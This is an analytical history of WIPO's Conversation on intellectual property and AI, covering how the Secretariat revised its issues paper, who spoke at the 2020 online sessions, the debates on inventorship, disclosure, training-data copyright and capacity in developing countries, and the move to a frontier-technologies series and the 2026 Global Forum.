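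Several respondents, including the Intellectual Property Owners Association, had noticed that the draft left out trademarks and trade secrets. Trademarks have no inventor or author, so AI affects them differently. Trademark law protects a brand against others that consumers might confuse with it, on the assumption that the shopper is a human with an imperfect memory. That assumption is weaker if a voice assistant chooses the product or offers only a few brands. The Member State that had complained about the order of the patent questions also asked who is responsible when an AI system recommends infringing products, and the Secretariat used that question word for word.

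Trade secret law protects confidential information. It suits training data and software that competitors cannot easily take apart, but secrecy also makes AI systems harder to examine. The Secretariat asked whether the law strikes the right balance, and whether there should be exceptions for some uses of AI, such as in judicial decisions.

The Secretariat changed some of the questions as well as the headings. It now began the inventorship questions by asking whether AI-generated inventions needed patents or a similar incentive at all, and it asked the same about copyright. It also addressed concealment by asking whether applicants should declare their use of AI or keep a log of how an invention came about.

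### Whether the questions were neutral

In the revised paper's introduction, the Secretariat said it had added sections where there was a clear gap, but only a limited number of follow-up questions. It had left out ethics, privacy and technical standards because WIPO's mandate covers only IP. It had made no changes where respondents disagreed, so as to "maintain a neutral position".

That rule is not entirely neutral, because it favors the Secretariat's original wording. If respondents disagree about a passage and the Secretariat leaves it alone, the side that preferred the original gets the text it wanted.

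The passage on autonomous invention shows why this mattered. A law that requires a human inventor has a gap if AI can invent without people, but may be adequate if it cannot. By stating that AI could do this, the Secretariat had partly answered the question of whether there was a problem. In the revised paper it wrote only that "the role of AI in the invention process is increasing" and that some applicants had named AI systems as inventors. It also softened the passage on copyright, replacing a statement that AI could produce works autonomously with one that it was increasingly capable of generating them.

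This was an improvement. The questions still concerned AI-generated inventions, which the glossary defined as involving no human intervention, but a sceptic could now answer them as hypothetical questions. The Secretariat was inconsistent, however, because it still wrote that AI systems might increasingly generate designs autonomously.

A list can also favour some answers by leaving others out. At the first session, Weibel had proposed letting a company count as the inventor. The European Union and at least one Member State asked the Secretariat to include this option, but the revised paper still offered only a human or an AI system. WIPO staff had certainly thought of the option, since WIPO's *AI and Intellectual Property* asks whether the definition of an inventor should extend to a company that controls the AI system. *AI and Intellectual Property* is an undated call for submissions based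 on the September panels. Its 17 questions are broader and also cover jobs in developing economies and the environmental impact of AI. On training, it treats copyright as the obstacle by asking whether copyright exceptions give developers enough access to data, while the Secretariat questioned developers' conduct in Issue 7 by asking whether they were infringing. Both questions are fair, but they would probably start different discussions.

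Bogataj Jančič and Dreyling, writing for the digital-rights groups Communia and Wikimedia Deutschland, objected that the draft dealt only with allocating IP rights, although many of the issues affected other areas of law and policy. They accepted that WIPO's mission explained this focus. The Australian Digital Alliance wanted explicit questions about access to knowledge and the rights of human users and creators.

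CIPIT's complaint was about poorer countries. It wrote that the revised paper "made no revisions or additions to the capacity issue", despite the comments from Africa. This is not quite right, because the Secretariat did add a question on how countries at a similar level of technological development might cooperate. But the question hardly met the concern, since cooperation among countries that all lack computing power, data and trained staff would do little to close the gap with countries that have them.

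The balance of the submissions may partly explain this. Roughly 140 of the 264 records on WIPO's list cover inventorship, and only about 50 cover capacity building. WIPO's limited mandate explains why the Secretariat did not add questions about infrastructure or employment, but not why Research ICT Africa's point is missing, because whether patents and copyright hinder technology transfer is an IP question.

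## The online sessions of 2020 and the wider name

The meeting Gurry had planned for May 2020 took place online from 7 to 9 July because of COVID-19. The Secretariat took the agenda from the revised issues paper and scheduled 12 of its 16 issues. Anyone could register, whereas in 2019 only governments and accredited observers could take part from the floor.

### Rules for an open meeting

The session ran for two hours a day, starting at 1 p.m. in Geneva, to suit as many time zones as possible. According to WIPO's *Procedures* (2020), interpreters worked in the six official languages of the United Nations. Anyone who wanted to speak had to write to the Secretariat by 23 June, two weeks ahead, and name the issue they would address. The Secretariat then drew up a list of speakers under the guidance of the chair, François Rivasseau, France's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva. Speakers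 had five minutes each. Rivasseau had "complete control of the proceedings", so nobody could speak without his permission, and he could call a speaker to order for going off the subject. He could add speakers during the meeting only in exceptional cases.

Anyone could attend the meeting and ask for the floor, but nobody had a right to it. Rivasseau could propose how the Conversation should continue, subject only to comments from Member States.

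These rules favoured prepared statements. Someone who disagreed with an earlier speaker could not count on a chance to reply, so in much of the July debate speakers set out their positions one after another. The agenda for the first day allowed 65 minutes for interventions by 25 listed speakers, less than three minutes each. James Love, the director of Knowledge Ecology International, wrote in his notes that the organisers had asked speakers that day to take no more than two or three minutes (KEI, 2020). On the second day, ten speakers had 85 minutes.

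Before the third session in November, WIPO said that if too many people applied to speak, it would try to cover as many points as possible, avoid duplicate statements and give preference to people who sent their texts early. This was sensible for a short meeting, but it makes the number of speakers on each side poor evidence of how widely people held a view. Applicants who were not chosen could still have their written statements published. WIPO received almost 100 written statements for the two sessions.

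### Who registered and who spoke

Gurry said at the opening that more than 2,000 people from 130 countries had registered (WIPO, 2020). Two days later, WIPO wrote in its closing press release that over 2,000 people from 130 countries had "followed the deliberations". The matching numbers suggest that WIPO reused the registration total, and some of those people probably never logged in.

WIPO also counted more than 50 speakers. Its provisional *List of Interventions* (2020), dated 2 July, has 51 speaking slots for 44 people, some of whom spoke on more than one day. Five guests introduced the topics.

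| Type of speaker | 7 July | 8 July | 9 July | Total places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member States and the European Union | 11 | 8 | 7 | 26 |
| Companies | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Industry and IP associations | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Library, user and public-interest groups | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Individuals | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 16 | 51 |

Governments held about half the places, but only 13 Member States were on the list. China, Ecuador, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom had three places each. Uganda was the only African state, although a Nigerian, Ayokunle Adetula, spoke as an individual. The three companies were IBM, Google and Tencent. IFPI, the international federation of record companies, was the only organisation from the creative industries, so writers and performers still had no organisation of their own on the list.

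Public registration widened the range of speakers. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, was not on the patent panel in 2019, but he had a speaking slot on the first day of the online session, when inventorship was on the agenda.

### Caution against urgency

IBM, which had applied for the most AI patents, agreed with Love's access-to-knowledge group on the main question of the first day. Love spoke directly after IBM's lawyer, Anita Shaw, and endorsed her view that nobody should set norms before understanding their effects. The library federation IFLA (2020) also warned that rules made too early could become ineffective or harmful.

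*Intellectual Property (IP) & Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account of the session by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, reports that the general opinion favoured caution and gives three reasons. AI was changing so fast that new laws could soon be out of date. Many speakers thought autonomous invention was still too distant to justify rebuilding the system. Hasty national laws could also differ from one another and create legal uncertainty, while a slower international process might produce a common approach.

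Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, was among those not content to wait. He called for a "quantum leap" in IP protection "both for and from artificial intelligence", though he wanted to reach it through dialogue. *A report on the second session in WIPO's conversation*, by Stephens and Bond, noted a tension between caution and urgency. One speaker said that AI-assisted inventions had existed for years and that inventorship was already a problem. Adetula pointed out that IP offices in the global south had not yet received an application naming AI as the inventor. Both could be right, since Thaler had filed his applications with offices in richer countries.

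A weakness of the third argument for caution is that delay at WIPO helps produce common rules only if countries also wait, and they weren't waiting. Representatives of several patent offices and the European Commission said they were holding their own consultations. Singapore was planning a new copyright exception, and the United Kingdom intended to consult in the autumn. Many speakers hoped the Conversation would help harmonise laws, but it had no way to slow the race between national laws that Gurry had warned about.

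Stephens and Bond found wide support for the Conversation, and neither they nor CIPIT recorded any Member State asking for AI to go to a rule-making committee instead. In November, Patrick Mugisha, from Uganda's science ministry, argued that regulating AI internationally would be unwise while countries were at such different levels of development.

### Whether to protect what AI generates

Many speakers thought existing law was adequate for AI-assisted work, because people were still using the AI as a tool. They disagreed about AI-generated work, and many opposed giving it patents or copyright.

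Love made the most detailed case against new rights. Supporters of a sui generis right usually justify it as protection for investment. Love replied that Europe had already tried this with databases, with bad results. The United States has no such database right and does not give broadcasters the special rights many other countries do, but it leads in database services and online streaming. Love added that lawmakers often leave exceptions out of new kinds of right, and that copyright terms of more than half a century make no sense for machines. His comparison with the United States shows that an industry can flourish without a special right. It is weaker evidence that the European rights did harm, because American firms had other advantages, including a large home market.

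Speakers on the other side warned that without legislation people would falsely claim to be the inventors or authors of AI-generated work, a pretence Weibel had criticised in 2019. They also feared that inventions could be lost or fall into the public domain. That danger depends on whether companies would keep their inventions secret without patents. If they would publish them anyway, the inventions would enter the public domain, as opponents of protection want. Some speakers proposed a sui generis right as a solution, and others answered that it could restrict competition.

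### Black boxes and deposits

Klaus Grabinski, a judge at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, opened the second day. He said AI could be patentable when it solved a technical problem by technical means, but an algorithm alone might not be. He expected the standard for obviousness to rise as skilled people used better tools. He left open how to judge an invention that an AI system produced without anyone setting the problem or guiding the search.

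Another contribution explained why this was hard. Patent law compares a clever inventor with an average skilled person. If the same AI system fills both roles, there is nothing to compare. An examiner could perhaps compare an unusually capable system with those in common use, but would then need to know what each could do on the date of the application.

Disclosure caused the most debate, according to Stephens and Bond. Grabinski said that offices should not grant patents for "black box inventions", whose workings the applicant does not explain. He said applicants should describe the AI's structure, how it works and how it interacts with its environment, in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. Others feared that strict requirements would expose trade secrets and hold back innovation.

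One speaker argued that applicants who had used AI only to find an invention might not need to mention the AI. If the system was public and easy to get, the invention was arguably obvious, because anyone could have reached it by routine experiment. If the system was not public, it was only one way of making the invention, and the applicant could describe the result without it. The first argument goes too far, because not every use of a widely available tool is routine. The second works for something like a chemical compound that others can make from a recipe, but not when the patent covers the AI itself. The speaker accepted that the applicant would then have to disclose the AI.

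Several speakers returned to the idea of a deposit system like the Budapest Treaty's, and some extended it from algorithms to training data. Stephens and Bond noted that nobody had settled what applicants needed to disclose, who would have access to the deposits or how much the system would cost. A deposit may be enough to reproduce an invention, because another researcher could run the deposited model and get the same result, just as a laboratory can grow a deposited microbe. But the researcher would not necessarily learn why the model worked, so a deposit would not meet Grabinski's demand for an explanation.

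Many participants preferred to leave patent law unchanged and give examiners clearer guidelines with worked examples. National offices could issue such guidelines without WIPO.

### Copyright in training data

Calls for caution were much weaker on the third day. According to CIPIT, most participants favoured wider rights to copy protected works for data analysis, even though this would mean changing the law in many countries. IFLA wanted legislators to avoid premature regulation and to create an enforceable exception for text and data mining that worked across borders. IFLA's two requests are compatible if regulation means new restrictions, but an exception that binds many countries would probably need a treaty.

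Kathleen O'Malley, an American appeals court judge, introduced the subject with two cases in which courts had allowed the mass copying of books for machine analysis. The courts treated it as fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyright works, because the copying did not give the public a substitute for the books. Speakers used similar reasoning to argue that training did no serious harm to rights holders. They added that wider access would promote research and let developers use more representative data, which would reduce bias.

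A few participants objected that new exceptions would weaken copyright. Others replied that the purpose of IP was to promote innovation for society's benefit. Exceptions also have legal limits. Fair use does not excuse every kind of training, and the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, allows exceptions only in special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's interests.

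CIPIT's majority partly reflects who was on the list. Library, research and user groups had four of the day's 16 places, and IFPI had one. The argument about harm also fits some systems better than others. A program that searches or counts words does not compete with novelists, but one that writes fiction might, even if it copies no sentence from the books it was trained on. Guadamuz had worried about such competition in 2019. By the twelfth session, in 2025, WIPO was reporting complaints from authors and creators that AI's unpaid use of their works undermined their right to license them.

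Participants also disagreed about rights in data itself. Some wanted a new right for valuable data that existing law protected poorly, such as sensor readings, because it would make licensing easier. Others thought a new right would discourage reuse. Love wanted less protection, arguing that AI markets tend towards monopoly and that competitors may need access to the leading firms' data. A possible compromise was a right of access with payment to whoever supplied the data.

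### The request for a priority list

With so many questions open, a Member State's delegate suggested that WIPO draw up a list of priorities, and Gurry said the Secretariat would study the idea. Stephens and Bond thought the most pressing topics were inventorship and authorship, the description of inventions in patents, and training data. CIPIT did not oppose a list but feared it would favour rich countries' problems. Inventorship seemed certain to be on the list, but nobody in July had mentioned countries' uneven capacity.

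WIPO's later timeline of its AI work does not include a priority list. The Secretariat devoted the next session to the four issues it had left out in July, including capacity, and so finished the old list before choosing priorities from it.

### The third session, November 2020

Gurry's second term had ended, and his successor, Daren Tang, opened the third session on 4 November 2020. WIPO counted 1,573 registered participants from 133 countries. Rivasseau chaired again under much the same rules. WIPO planned for a few Member State delegates to attend in Geneva and for everyone else to join online. Tang said that policymakers should examine AI across the whole IP system instead of one right at a time, which was also an argument for keeping the discussion outside the specialised committees.

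The discussion began with definitions, and many participants found it unclear how much human intervention counted as "material". CIPIT's *WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* records several answers. Daniela Simone thought it depended on the IP right in question, but Claes Hedlund worried that a blurred boundary would make the law inconsistent. Three speakers proposed three categories instead of two. Takeshi Ueno of the Japan Intellectual Property Association distinguished inventions made with a human who qualified as an inventor, those made with a human who did not, and those made with no human involved.

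Ueno's version is the most useful for patents because his middle category covers the one-line request that the paper's two definitions left out, and because it relies on a test that patent offices already apply. It would not transfer easily to copyright, which has a different test for authorship.

On trademarks, Tiki Dare, the president-elect of the International Trademark Association, described a smart refrigerator that orders groceries and chooses its own repairs. She asked who the average consumer is when a machine does the shopping. Lee Curtis, another speaker, also saw a problem with voice assistants but expected trademark law to adapt, as it had when supermarkets replaced traditional shopkeepers and when the internet arrived. The comparison with shopkeepers is a good one because they too could steer customers towards particular brands, although a customer could ask a shopkeeper for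 a reason. Leopoldo Belda-Soriano of Spain's patent office pointed out that it is hard to know why an algorithm picked a product, which would make it harder to assign blame if the product was counterfeit.

The last part of the day dealt with capacity and with AI in IP offices. Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri of CIPIT said that innovators in developing countries often build on technology from abroad, so strict IP rules could cut them off from the knowledge they need. She asked for better access to data for the same reason. CIPIT also wanted safeguards for data from developing countries, like those for genetic resources such as native plants, to stop outsiders from registering private rights in the data. These aims conflict unless the rules distinguish local developers who need the data from foreign companies that might appropriate it.

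Speakers made many practical suggestions for IP offices, including staff exchanges and training courses. Andrey Sekretov of the Eurasian Patent Office proposed that WIPO share AI systems it had already trained. CIPIT supported this provided offices adapted the systems to local conditions, since a model trained on other countries' data could give biased results. Yuri Zubov of Russia's IP office warned that people who did not understand the systems might not trust them. The contributions that CIPIT reported dealt much less with the formal agenda question of who should be accountable when an AI system wrongly refuses an application.

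In closing, Tang said the discussions had been quite conceptual and suggested turning to a few concrete issues. One idea was to hold talks with policymakers and IP offices about how AI affects their own work. CIPIT agreed with the narrower focus but opposed narrowing participation. It said few IP offices from developing countries had taken part, so a meeting mainly for offices could exclude the people from other sectors who had spoken about those countries' needs.

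### From AI to frontier technologies

In 2021 WIPO gave the series a broader name, the WIPO Conversation on IP and Frontier Technologies, although it narrowed the topics. WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies* said that the term "frontier technologies" had "no agreed definition". Its examples included blockchain, the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet), 3D printing and genetic engineering. WIPO argued that these technologies were merging and that together they strained an IP system built for human creators, physical goods and slower change. It also noted that AI had the most patents, while the Internet of Things had the largest estimated market.

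The argument is convincing for data, because connected devices and AI systems both depend on it, but it is less clear what genetic engineering and 3D printing have in common as IP problems. In practice the label left WIPO free to choose a subject for each session. The first session under the new name, in September 2021, was about data, and WIPO's *Data is the Fuel of the Future Economy* reported that over 1,000 people from 113 countries tuned in live. Of the nine sessions held under the new name, six were mainly about AI, and the others covered data, technology for IP offices and the metaverse.

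The series ended after 12 sessions, the last of them on synthetic media in October 2025. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* counts nearly 20,000 participants in total and describes the new annual forum as a response to demand for more focused, Member State-led discussion of AI alone. Other frontier technologies now have a separate event. Wang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, that the first Global Forum met in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026 and discussed inventorship, authorship and AI training. Like the earlier series, the Forum does not set norms. That remains the role of the standing committees, where, according to WIPO, Member States have also begun to discuss AI.
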